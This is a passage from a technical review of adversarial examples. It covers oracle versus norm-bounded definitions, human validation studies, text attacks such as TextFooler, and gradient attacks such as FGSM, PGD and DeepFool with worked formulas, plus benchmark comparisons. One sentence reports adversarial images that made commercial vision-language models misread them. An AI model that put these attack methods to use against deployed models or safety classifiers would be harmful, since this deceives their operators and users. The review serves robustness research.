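| PGD-trained | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The undefended network is useless by the standard measure, but its labels matched people's most often when a digit really had changed. The numbers of relabelled digits are small, but the pattern also appeared when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with limits ε from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits detected real changes of class less often, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

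One network is mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change within 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at this limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is no longer right for many of these digits.

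A network can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a small artificial task. The true label is the sign of an input's first number, which is always +1/2 or −1/2. The second number is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in a tidied-up dataset the two might agree 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second number is then about 95% accurate, and remains so when an attacker moves every number by up to 0.99. Moving the first number by slightly more than 0.5 changes the true label, but the classifier's output stays the same.

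In MNIST, the number of bright pixels seems to be a feature of this kind. It helps to identify an 8 in the dataset and survives changes of 0.4, but few people would define an 8 that way. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made such shortcuts less useful, and the networks agreed with people more often. Those trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

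### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

The natural response is to look for a better distance than a p-norm. Tramèr and colleagues show how much a perfect one would have to do. Writing O for the oracle's label, they call a distance aligned with the oracle if, whenever O(x) = O(x₁) and O(x) ≠ O(x₂),

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

To replace the oracle, a distance measure must place every picture of a cat closer to all other pictures of cats than to any picture of something else. Their lemma states that building such a measure is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

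For one direction of the proof, suppose someone has an aligned distance. They then need only one labelled example of each class, or ten examples for handwritten digits, to classify every new picture correctly. They give each picture the label of the nearest example. If the picture shows a cat, alignment ensures that the cat example is nearer than all the others.

Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier f can define dist(x, x′) as 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Because f is perfect, this distance is 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 between inputs of different classes, so it is aligned.

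An attacker with an aligned distance would therefore not need a stand-in for the oracle, and a defender could use the distance to classify. But a limit on perturbations can be useful without meeting this strict definition. It only has to separate harmless from harmful changes near the pictures people actually start from, and it can make some mistakes. The lemma rules out a perfect replacement for the oracle, but not better approximations than a p-norm.

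### Smaller limits and learned distances

The simplest repair is to lower ε until no allowed change can alter the label. Sharif and colleagues point out that many genuine adversarial examples may then fall outside the limit too. They also consider a separate limit for each input. The calculation with L_g(x, 0)/C supports this idea in principle, but they know of no automatic way to set such limits, and without one a person may have to judge every picture. Even a perfectly chosen limit for each input would protect only against invariance-based errors, and the shifted 3 would still exceed the limit.

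Structural similarity, the index used in several earlier studies, has the same two faults as a norm. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 between a photograph of a horse and a slightly rotated or shifted copy, where 1 means identical. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89. When they replaced one actor's face with another's, the altered picture scored 0.95 against the original, higher than a copy with random noise.

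Learned distances compare a neural network's internal responses to two pictures. The best known is LPIPS ("learned perceptual image patch similarity"). *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits attacks with LPIPS instead of a p-norm, and reports a correlation of 0.94 between one version of LPIPS and how easily people could see the changes across several kinds of attack. Any p-norm would probably correlate much less well when the attacks include recolouring and bending the image.

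However, the 0.94 concerns whether people see a change, whereas the oracle condition concerns whether the change alters the label they give. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, found that the same version of LPIPS failed to separate changes that alter the label from changes that don't. A version based on an adversarially trained network separated them well.

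A learned distance is also a neural network, and an attacker can fool it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can often reverse which of two images such a metric rates as more similar to a third, while human judgments stay the same. An attack limited by LPIPS may therefore find a weakness in LPIPS instead of one in the classifier.

People can judge how far an altered picture is from the original. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), a search program proposed up to 20 altered pictures at a time, people chose the five closest to the original, and the program generated the next batch from those. In one experiment, the 20 participants' rankings were consistent with each other but differed from the 1-norm's ranking. This method brings the oracle back into the search and requires people to take part in every round.

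### Doing without a single limit

Hosseini and Poovendran dropped the norm. They wrote the adversarial generation problem with labels instead of scores and with human vision as the oracle. Like Balda and colleagues with g, they could not evaluate this oracle, so they searched only among colour shifts, assuming that people recognise objects mainly by shape. The assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs, but would fail for a classifier that has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. It also does not imply that the change is unnoticeable, and participants in the *SCOOTER* study easily spotted colour shifts of this kind.

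Defenders have a different problem because they must choose which label to train the network to give. Addepalli and colleagues divide the images within ε of x into an oracle-invariant set, which the oracle labels the same as x, and an oracle-sensitive set, which it labels differently. Ordinary adversarial training uses the original label for both. In their example, a frog altered by up to 16/255 looks partly like a deer, but the network is still trained to label it "frog". Doubling the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255 cut a standard PGD-trained network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 81% to 65%.

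Their own method starts with small perturbations and raises the limit gradually. Up to 12/255, it trains in the ordinary way. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of perturbed image:

- To get oracle-invariant images, it maximises the classifier's loss minus a multiple of the LPIPS distance from the original, and trains the network to give the answer it gives for the original.
- To get oracle-sensitive images, it maximises the loss alone, which in a robust network tends to produce pictures that really look like another class. The training target is a blend of the network's answers for the original and for a more strongly altered version.

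The network may thus learn to classify the altered frog as "partly frog, partly deer". Addepalli and colleagues report better results than earlier methods at both 16/255 and 8/255. But nobody labels the altered images during training. The method uses the network's own outputs in place of the oracle's, so if the network misclassifies an image as a deer, training reinforces the mistake.

They also treat every change up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible and hence harmless, based on example images. The later human study estimated that 10% of labels no longer fit, which suggests that this is too optimistic for attacks on a strong robust network. A finer rule might depend on the image. Addepalli and colleagues found that an image's contrast is related to whether a change within the limit can alter its label, perhaps because a smaller change can erase a faint object.

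### Text has no obvious distance

A change to an image can be too small for anyone to see, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different pieces of text can always be told apart. Counting edits doesn't help much, because changing "summer's" to "winter's" in Shakespeare's line about a summer's day takes only a few letters but alters the meaning, while a line full of misspellings and digits can be many edits away from the original and still be readable.

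Attacks on text therefore impose other conditions, such as preserving the meaning, preserving the grammar, or not looking suspicious. Preserving the meaning usually preserves the correct label, but not always. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

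TextFooler, a well-known attack, replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier gives a different answer. How often people judge its examples valid depends on the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the attack, asked people to label original and altered texts. The labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and for 85% of sentence pairs in a test of whether one sentence follows from the other. On pairs of questions, *AdvExpander* (2020) found that people gave the correct label to only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer". A film review's verdict can stay clear despite a few odd words, but one wrong word can easily change the meaning of a question.

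Morris and colleagues asked people directly whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 as the standard. TextFooler scored 3.28 and an older attack, GeneticAttack, scored 2.70. One of TextFooler's successful attacks changed a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

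They then made TextFooler stricter. The new version accepted a substitution only if a grammar checker found no new errors and two similarity scores, one for the words and one for the sentences, exceeded thresholds chosen with the help of human ratings. Average meaning ratings rose to about 4. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews, from 86.6% to 10.6% on another, and from 93.2% to 5.3% on reviews of businesses.

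Some of the lost successes were probably valid. Thresholds this strict probably reject many harmless substitutions too, and L_g > 0 doesn't require the review to keep its meaning, only to stay positive or negative. The results still show that a success rate means little unless we also check how the attack changed the text.

Since people cannot check every candidate, most attacks use a second language model to measure similarity. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) found that such scores generally matched human judgments of meaning, and did so better than BLEU, a measure of word overlap. But the similarity model can also be fooled, and Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls a text that does this a second-order adversarial example. In one case, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". The similarity model accepted the change, so an attack would have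 counted the classifier's new answer as an error, although it was correct.

To find out how common this is, Morris attacked the similarity models directly, replacing at least three words with their opposites and looking for texts the models still rated similar. At any threshold, Morris found ordinary adversarial examples more than twice as often as second-order ones. Most reported successes may therefore be real errors by the classifier, though the comparison depends on how effective each attack was.

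### Do real attackers face such a limit?

All these repairs assume that the attacker has to stay close to a given input in some sense. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt this. They describe five sets of rules for attackers, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect.
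2. The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, but must preserve its content.
3. The attacker may submit anything that looks like a real input.
4. The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content, such as a sales message or a working virus.
5. The attacker may submit anything at all.

They found realistic cases for the last four but no compelling one for the first. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because the viewers are on the attacker's side. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera. A less visible change would help the attacker in some cases, but an attacker who can't make an undetectable change will use a more visible one.

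Replacing the oracle with a norm bound moves the problem from one of the loosest sets of rules to the strictest. The original condition L_g > 0 is nearer to the fourth set, because η can be any vector and an attacker could therefore replace a photograph of one cat with a photograph of another without changing the oracle's label. A norm bound comes closest to the first set, but Gilmer and colleagues consider it a poor match even there, because shifting a picture by one pixel is subtle to people and large in any p-norm.

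Researchers often justify studying small perturbations with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could just knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car needs to cope with a missing sign anyway. A sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs could make the car less safe.

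This objection is strong against presenting norm-bounded robustness as security, but much weaker against using the limit as a controlled test. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that people cannot notice changes with a sufficiently small p-norm, and a classifier that changes its answer under such a change has made a mistake, whether or not any criminal would exploit it. The guacamole cat is evidence of a defect in Inception v3 even though it threatens nobody. Passing the test, however, shows little about how a classifier handles recolouring, rotation or a bag over the sign.

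A fixed limit also makes attacks comparable. In research on text, the TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack had achieved, but the gain came from accepting worse substitutions rather than from a better search method. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same conditions, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under TextFooler's loose conditions and by 12.0% to 10.6% under strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

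## Solving the search with gradients

Even when a norm bound replaces the oracle, the margin L_f can be non-convex. Balda and colleagues replace the margin with a linear approximation, and the resulting problem has an exact solution. Several well-known attacks use versions of this solution, and most of them apply it many times in small steps.

### Linearising the margin

Let L be the margin of the unaltered input, L_f(x, 0), which is positive because the classifier starts out correct. Let ∇L be the gradient of the margin at that point. For a small perturbation,

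L_f(x, η) ≈ L + η·∇L,

where η·∇L is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the margin is smooth, the error of this approximation shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, so halving a small perturbation cuts the error to about a quarter.

To obtain ∇L, a computer first runs a forward pass, which computes the scores from the input, and then a backward pass, which multiplies the layers' derivatives together from the scores back to the input. Balda and colleagues write out this product in their first paper. Each layer contributes its weight matrix and the slopes of its activation functions, which are simple non-linear functions applied to the layer's output. One backward pass gives the whole gradient, even for an image whose gradient has hundreds of thousands of entries.

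Near x, the margin L is the score of the original label c minus that of the highest-scoring other label l, so ∇L is ∇f_c − ∇f_l. The approximation leaves out all other labels, including any that would score higher than l a short distance away.

The linearised problem is to find η such that

L + η·∇L < 0 and ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

The first condition allows everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the second allows a ball around the original input, or a cube if p is infinity. Both sets are convex, so standard methods can solve the problem efficiently. Balda and colleagues note that Hein and Andriushchenko derived the same problem in 2017.

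### When the linearised problem has no solution

A solution exists only if the ball reaches past the flat boundary, which depends on how far a perturbation of size ε can lower the margin. The dual norm gives the answer. The dual norm of a vector v is the largest value that a·v can take when ‖a‖_p ≤ 1, and it equals ‖v‖_q, where

q = p/(p − 1), or equivalently 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The 2-norm is its own dual, and the 1-norm and infinity-norm are each other's.

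Under the infinity-norm, every entry of a must lie between −1 and 1, so a·v is largest when a_i is 1 wherever v_i is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. The maximum is Σ|v_i|, the 1-norm of v. Under the 2-norm, a·v is largest when a has length 1 and points in the same direction as v, and the maximum is the length of v.

A perturbation within the limit can therefore lower the linearised margin by at most ε‖∇L‖_q:

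L + η·∇L ≥ L − ε‖∇L‖_q.

If ε‖∇L‖_q < L, the right-hand side is positive, so no allowed perturbation makes the left-hand side negative and the linearised problem has no solution. This is Theorem 1 of Balda and colleagues. There is also no solution when ε‖∇L‖_q = L, because the lowest possible value is then exactly zero. Any larger ε gives a solution. Under the approximation, the label can therefore change once the perturbation's norm exceeds L/‖∇L‖_q.

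This ratio is the distance formula for linear classifiers with the gradient replacing the difference in weights, so for a deep network it only estimates the distance. Balda and colleagues write that an adversarial perturbation must be at least this large, but their proof covers only the linearised problem. A guarantee would require a bound on how fast the margin can fall throughout the ball, not just at its centre.

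Suppose an input has two entries, with margin L = 2 and ∇L = (3, −4). The gradient has a 2-norm of 5, so the smallest perturbation that reaches the linearised boundary has a 2-norm of 2/5 = 0.4. The gradient's 1-norm is 7, so the smallest infinity-norm is 2/7, or about 0.29. Its largest entry is 4 in absolute value, so the smallest 1-norm is 2/4 = 0.5. An attacker with an infinity-norm limit of 0.25 can lower the linearised margin by at most 0.25 × 7 = 1.75, from 2 to 0.25.

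### Keeping one condition and optimising the other

Balda and colleagues keep one of the two conditions and come as close as possible to meeting the other, so that the problem always has a solution.

One option is to keep the norm bound and make the linearised margin as low as possible. They call this the gradient-based norm-constrained method. Its solution is

η = −ε · sign(∇L) ⊙ |∇L|^(q−1) / ‖∇L‖_q^(q−1),

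where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the sign, absolute value and power also apply to each entry separately. This perturbation has a norm of exactly ε and lowers the linearised margin by ε‖∇L‖_q, the most that the dual norm allows.

For the 2-norm, the formula becomes −ε∇L/‖∇L‖₂, a step down the gradient. For the infinity-norm, it becomes −ε sign(∇L), so every entry changes by the full ε, however small its gradient. For the 1-norm, the best solution changes only the entry with the largest gradient. Lowd and Meek's spammer does the same against a linear filter when all features are equally hard to change.

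The result may still leave the original label in place. The other option is to require L + η·∇L ≤ 0 and make ‖η‖_p as small as possible. The best direction is the same, and the least norm is L/‖∇L‖_q, so putting that in place of ε gives

η = −L · sign(∇L) ⊙ |∇L|^(q−1) / ‖∇L‖_q^q.

In the example, the 2-norm solution is −2 × (3, −4)/25 = (−0.24, 0.32). It has a norm of 0.4 and reduces the margin to zero, since it changes the margin by −0.72 − 1.28 = −2. The infinity-norm solution is (−2/7, 2/7).

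Balda and colleagues print this formula as their equation (9) with the exponent q − 1 in the denominator instead of q. For the 2-norm, the example then gives (−1.2, 1.6), which is five times the correct length and would take the linearised margin to −8. For the infinity-norm, it gives (−2, 2), which is seven times the correct length. The mistake multiplies the correct perturbation by ‖∇L‖_q, so when that norm is below 1, the step stops short of the boundary.

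It is presumably a misprint, since their own remark after Theorem 1 gives the least norm correctly. The corrected formula also matches those in two other papers. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the corresponding DeepFool step with the squared 2-norm in the denominator, and Zhang, Chang and colleagues derive the step for a general norm in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019).

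Balda and colleagues say that this second solution, unlike the first, can fool the classifier. This claim is too strong for a deep network, where the real margin may still be positive at the predicted boundary. Even if the approximation is exact, the solution only reaches a tie. Zhang and colleagues mention the common remedy of aiming slightly beyond the boundary. The second solution also has no upper limit on its size.

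Neither formula accounts for the legal range of pixel values. Suppose the first entry in the example is already 0, the lowest value allowed. Cutting (−0.24, 0.32) back to (0, 0.32) lowers the linearised margin by only 1.28. The smallest allowed perturbation that lowers it by 2 is (0, 0.5). Zhang and colleagues' attack makes this kind of correction by recalculating the step for the entries that can still move. Under an infinity-norm bound, the attacker can cut back any value that leaves the legal range and still have the best solution to the linearised problem, because each entry has its own limit.

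Balda and colleagues say one advantage of their approach is that an attacker can add further convex conditions. They also adapt it to attacks that change a single pixel, although the single-pixel condition is not convex. A colour pixel has three entries in x, so they add up the absolute gradients of the three, pick the pixel with the highest total, and change all three of its values by ε.

### How small changes add up

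A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. Suppose the absolute values of the gradient entries average 0.01. Changing one typical colour value by 8/255 then moves the margin by about 0.0003. Changing all of them by 8/255, each in the direction that lowers the margin, moves it by

8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

The picture looks almost the same, but to the extent that the linear approximation holds, the change eliminates any margin below 0.96. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every gradient entry had an absolute value of 0.01, adding or subtracting 8/255 at random would typically move the margin by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less. This helps explain why networks misclassified Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial digits but could still classify many very noisy digits correctly.

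In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that neural networks are too linear to resist such perturbations, and cited as evidence how well a single linear step works. In one test, a maxout network, which builds its outputs from the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs with an average confidence of 97.6%. Balda and colleagues mention that Tanay and Griffin later challenged this explanation. A successful linear step shows that the gradient points in a useful direction, but not that the network is close to linear all the way to the boundary.

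### From one formula to the best-known attacks

The attack in that test was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step,

η = ε sign(∇J),

where J is the loss used in training, normally cross-entropy. This is the norm-constrained solution for the infinity-norm with −J in place of the margin. It needs only one gradient, but it inherits the weakness of cross-entropy as a stand-in for the margin.

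The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in 2016, divides the single step of FGSM into many small ones and computes a new gradient before each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random starting point within the limit. If a step takes the perturbation outside the limit, the usual version of PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Under an infinity-norm bound, this means clipping each entry to between −ε and ε.

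PGD became the standard attack through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Madry and colleagues used it to train robust networks. They replaced each training input with its attacked version and adjusted the network to lower the loss on that version. They justified this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for continuously differentiable functions, the adjustment also lowers the worst-case loss if the attack has found the worst perturbation. PGD is not guaranteed to find that perturbation for a deep network, but in their experiments the loss under attack fell consistently during training.

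Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to measure how small a successful perturbation can be. Each DeepFool step therefore uses the minimum-norm solution. First, the attack chooses which rival to aim for by computing

|f_c − f_l| / ‖∇f_c − ∇f_l‖_q

for every rival l and taking the lowest value, which belongs to the nearest linearised boundary. It then steps onto that boundary, recomputes everything and repeats until the label changes.

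The nearest rival class is not always the one with the highest score. With scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.2 for dog and 0.5 for fox, cat leads dog by 0.8 and fox by 1.5. If the gradient of the cat–dog difference has a norm of 2 and that of the cat–fox difference has a norm of 5, the estimated distances are 0.4 for dog and 0.3 for fox. DeepFool therefore steps toward fox, while a step down the gradient of L_f moves toward dog.

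Balda and colleagues present these attacks as different settings of one procedure. The table lists the function each attack linearises and whether the attack repeats the step or linearises at a randomly shifted point.

| Attack | Function it linearises | Repeated? | Random shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy | No | No |
| BIM | Cross-entropy | Yes | No |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | Yes | Yes |
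| DeepFool | Margin over the rival with the nearest linearised boundary | Yes | No |
| Ensemble attack | Cross-entropy of a different, known network | Yes | No |
| Targeted attacks | Margin over the target label | Yes | Yes |
| Balda and colleagues' iterative attack | L_f | Yes | Yes |

The ensemble attack is for networks whose parameters the attacker doesn't know, and it relies on perturbations made for one network also working on another. The objective for targeted attacks, f_c − f_t, ignores classes other than c that could score higher than t.

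The same bounded search works on vision-language models, with similarity between embeddings (a network's internal representations of images) in place of class scores. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on public image encoders to make pictures that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other commercial models misread.

### The iterative algorithm, step by step

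Balda and colleagues' iterative attack spends the limit ε in T equal portions:

1. Start with η = 0.
2. Add a random offset to η, if the attacker wants one, and compute the gradient of the margin at the resulting point.
3. Use the closed-form solution to find the best step of norm ε/T for that gradient.
4. Add the step to η, and go back to the second stage until there have been T steps.

No correction is necessary to keep η within the limit, because T steps of norm ε/T can't add up to more than ε.

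A curved margin shows why the repetition helps. Let

L_f = 2 + 3η₁ − 4η₂ + 8η₂²,

which has the same starting margin of 2 and the same starting gradient (3, −4) as before. Suppose the infinity-norm limit is 0.6. A single step goes to (−0.6, 0.6), where the linear approximation predicts a margin of 2 − 0.6 × 7 = −2.2. The real margin is 0.68, so the attack fails. Three steps of 0.2 succeed:

| | η | Margin | Gradient |
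|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 2 | (3, −4) |
| After step 1 | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.92 | (3, −0.8) |
| After step 2 | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.48 | (3, 2.4) |
| After step 3 | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.28 | (3, −0.8) |

By the end of the second step, raising η₂ has started to increase the margin. The third step uses the gradient at this new point, so it lowers η₂ again.

The printed algorithm has an indexing error. It numbers the starting point η₁ but returns η_T after T steps instead of η_{T+1}, which leaves out the last step. In this example it would return (−0.4, 0.4), where the margin is still positive. With T = 1 it would return the unaltered input. The printed version also maximises the negated margin, which gives the same result as minimising the margin.

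The printed algorithm applies the random offset only when computing the gradient, then adds its step to the old η without the offset. Ordinary PGD starts from the random point itself, as Balda and colleagues describe in their first paper. The fixed portions are another difference. An entry can reach the edge of the limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step, so one early step in the wrong direction permanently puts part of the range out of reach. PGD can take larger steps because it pulls the result back inside the limit each time.

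DeepFool also needs several steps on the curved margin. Its first step, to (−0.24, 0.32), leaves a margin of 0.82, and its second leaves 0.06. Because this margin curves upwards, every step stops slightly short of the boundary, so there is good reason to aim a little beyond it.

Repeated minimum-norm steps do not guarantee the smallest perturbation. Each DeepFool step moves towards the boundary nearest the current point, without checking whether another point on the boundary lies closer to the original input. Zhang and colleagues warn that its result can be far from the best one. Their attack, MarginAttack, alternates between a step towards the boundary, much like DeepFool's, and a step that brings the input closer to the original while keeping the margin roughly constant. They proved that this converges, but only under several assumptions and once the search is close enough to a local optimum.

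### The experiments of 2018

Balda and colleagues tested their attacks for MNIST digits on a fully connected network with hidden layers of 150 and 100 units, and on LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they used Network in Network (NIN) and a 40-layer DenseNet. All the attacks used the infinity-norm, and DeepFool could take up to 50 steps.

They measured the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images that an attack gets misclassified, at different values of ε. At a given ε, their one-step margin attack fooled the networks more often than FGSM, and the iterative version fooled them more often than DeepFool and PGD. Another one-step attack, which needs less computation because it lowers the original label's score without considering the other labels' scores, fooled the networks about as often as FGSM. Iterative attacks generally beat one-step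 attacks, but on one network for each dataset the difference was not always significant.

The comparison between the two one-step attacks supports using the margin, because they differ mainly in the function they linearise. But Balda and colleagues published the fooling ratios only as graphs. None of the four networks had a defence either, so the ranking might not hold for networks that are hard to fool. Balda and colleagues thought PGD might still be the better choice for adversarial training.

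They also proposed a measure of a network's robustness, ρ̂₂, the average of L/‖∇L‖_q over the test images, which takes only one gradient per image to compute. They compared it with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' measure, ρ̂₁, which averages the size of the smallest successful perturbation divided by the size of the image. The last column gives the smallest ε at which DeepFool's fooling ratio exceeded 99%.

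| Network | Ordinary test error | ρ̂₁ | ρ̂₂ | ε for over 99% fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.9% | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.164 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 13.8% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 5.2% | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The networks rank in the same order on all three measures, with LeNet-5 the most robust and DenseNet the least. DenseNet made far fewer ordinary errors than NIN but was easier to fool. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.010 is less than three of the 255 brightness levels.

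The agreement on rank is encouraging but covers only four networks. The sizes agree less well. On the fully connected network, ρ̂₂ is almost as large as ρ̂₁, but on the two CIFAR-10 networks it is only a third as large. Dividing by the size of the image probably accounts for only a little of the difference, since the largest pixel value in most images is close to 1. A likelier explanation is that the margin of these deeper networks falls more slowly further from the image than the first gradient predicts, so one linear step underestimates the distance. The measure can also overestimate it, because a network with very small gradients gets a high score whether or not it is robust.

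### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report experiments in which it beats older ones. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that these experiments use different networks, measures and amounts of computation. They ran 102 implementations of about 20 gradient attacks on the same networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, with and without defences. They limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps.

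They score an attack by how close it comes to the best result that anyone in the comparison achieved. For each image, they take the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack. From these they draw a curve of the share of images still correctly classified at each ε, and they draw the same kind of curve for each single attack. The optimality score is

(A − a) / (A − a*),

where a is the area under the attack's curve, a* is the area under the best curve, and A is the area there would be if no attack ever succeeded. If A = 0.090, a* = 0.030 and a = 0.045, the score is 0.045/0.060, or 75%.

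Attacks with a fixed ε have to be combined with a search for the smallest ε that works. The researchers doubled ε after each failure and halved it after each success until they had a lower and an upper limit, then narrowed the gap between them. These are some of the results for the infinity norm on CIFAR-10. APGD ("auto-PGD") is a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically.

| Attack | Optimality score | Backward passes per image |
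|---|---|---|
| APGD | 97.5% | 755 |
| BIM | 94.6% | 989 |
| FGSM | 62.9% | 20 |
| DeepFool | 46.8% | 128 |

Part of the gap arises because FGSM and DeepFool used a fraction of the computation. The table also uses the best implementations of APGD and BIM but the worst of FGSM and DeepFool. Still, DeepFool's low score is striking for an attack designed to find minimal perturbations, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' warning. BIM, which is little more than repeated FGSM, comes within three points of APGD.

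Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or project it, for example by taking only its sign, so that the size of the gradient does not determine the size of the step. None of them keeps the step size fixed, and they generally start with large steps and reduce them. They only occasionally use momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next.

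An attack's implementation can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the optimality of APGD on CIFAR-10 under the 1-norm falls from 90.9% in one software library to 26% in another. The weaker version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it uses up its passes before it can try smaller values of ε. Anyone who tested a network with that version could easily mistake the network for a robust one.

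On ImageNet, the version of APGD that uses a form of the logit margin by default scored 97.0% under the infinity-norm and 95.9% under the 2-norm, while the version that uses cross-entropy scored 39.1% and 36.2%. The benchmark did not test whether the loss alone caused the gap, but the result is consistent with the argument for the margin.

### AutoAttack and its newest rival

AutoAttack, the standard test on leaderboards, runs four attacks in sequence. The first two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a logit margin rescaled to cancel the overall size of the logits. The third, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth, Square, uses random search and needs no gradient.

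In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this combination. They used 17 defended networks to decide which minimum-norm attacks to combine and how many passes to give each. At each stage they made the addition that most improved the average optimality score per extra pass. They then tested the combinations on 13 other defended networks, with 1,000 images for each. The table compares their largest combination, which uses up to 12,000 passes per image, with AutoAttack. The middle columns cover the values of ε at which AutoAttack normally runs, and the last covers the whole curve.

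| Norm | Networks on which it matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual ε | Mean difference in robust accuracy at the usual ε | Networks on which it matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 13 of 13 |
| 2-norm | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 12 of 13 |
| Infinity-norm | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 10 of 13 |

The largest gap was on an ImageNet network with a 2-norm limit of 3, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the new combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for almost 5% of the images. For the infinity-norm, the most studied norm, the two methods give nearly the same figures. That may mean both are close to the true answer, but most of the attacks in both depend on gradients and could fail on the same images.

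The gains from better defences are far larger than these differences between attacks. In 2018, DeepFool fooled Balda and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 networks on over 99% of images with an ε of 0.018 or less. The two best CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 comparison, both trained to resist attacks, classified 67.8% of images correctly under AutoAttack at a larger ε of 8/255 (about 0.031).

A minimum-norm version of APGD, one of the attacks in the new combinations, still uses the linearised problem. It sets its first limit on the perturbation's size by using the dual norm of the gradient to make a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. It then lowers the limit towards the size of the smallest perturbation that has worked so far, and raises it again when a step fails.

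Scionis and colleagues also found that the ranking of networks depends heavily on ε. When they varied the 2-norm limit for AutoAttack, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. The ranking also depends on the norm, and the network that came first under the infinity-norm was in the bottom half under the other three measures they used. They therefore recommend comparing whole curves. More computation can only uncover smaller perturbations, so it can only lower a network's curve. If a short test already puts a new network below an established one that has had the full test, testing can stop.

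## Where gradients mislead or do not exist

Nearly all of these attacks follow a gradient. If the gradient is zero, wrong or unstable, the search can fail even when the classifier is easy to fool. A test that measures robustness by counting failed searches will then make the classifier look robust.

### Why attackers use scores instead of decisions

A small enough change to any of a picture's colour values does not change its label, unless the picture lies exactly on a decision boundary. The decision k(x) is therefore constant around almost every input, and its gradient there is zero. On the boundary the label jumps, so no gradient exists.

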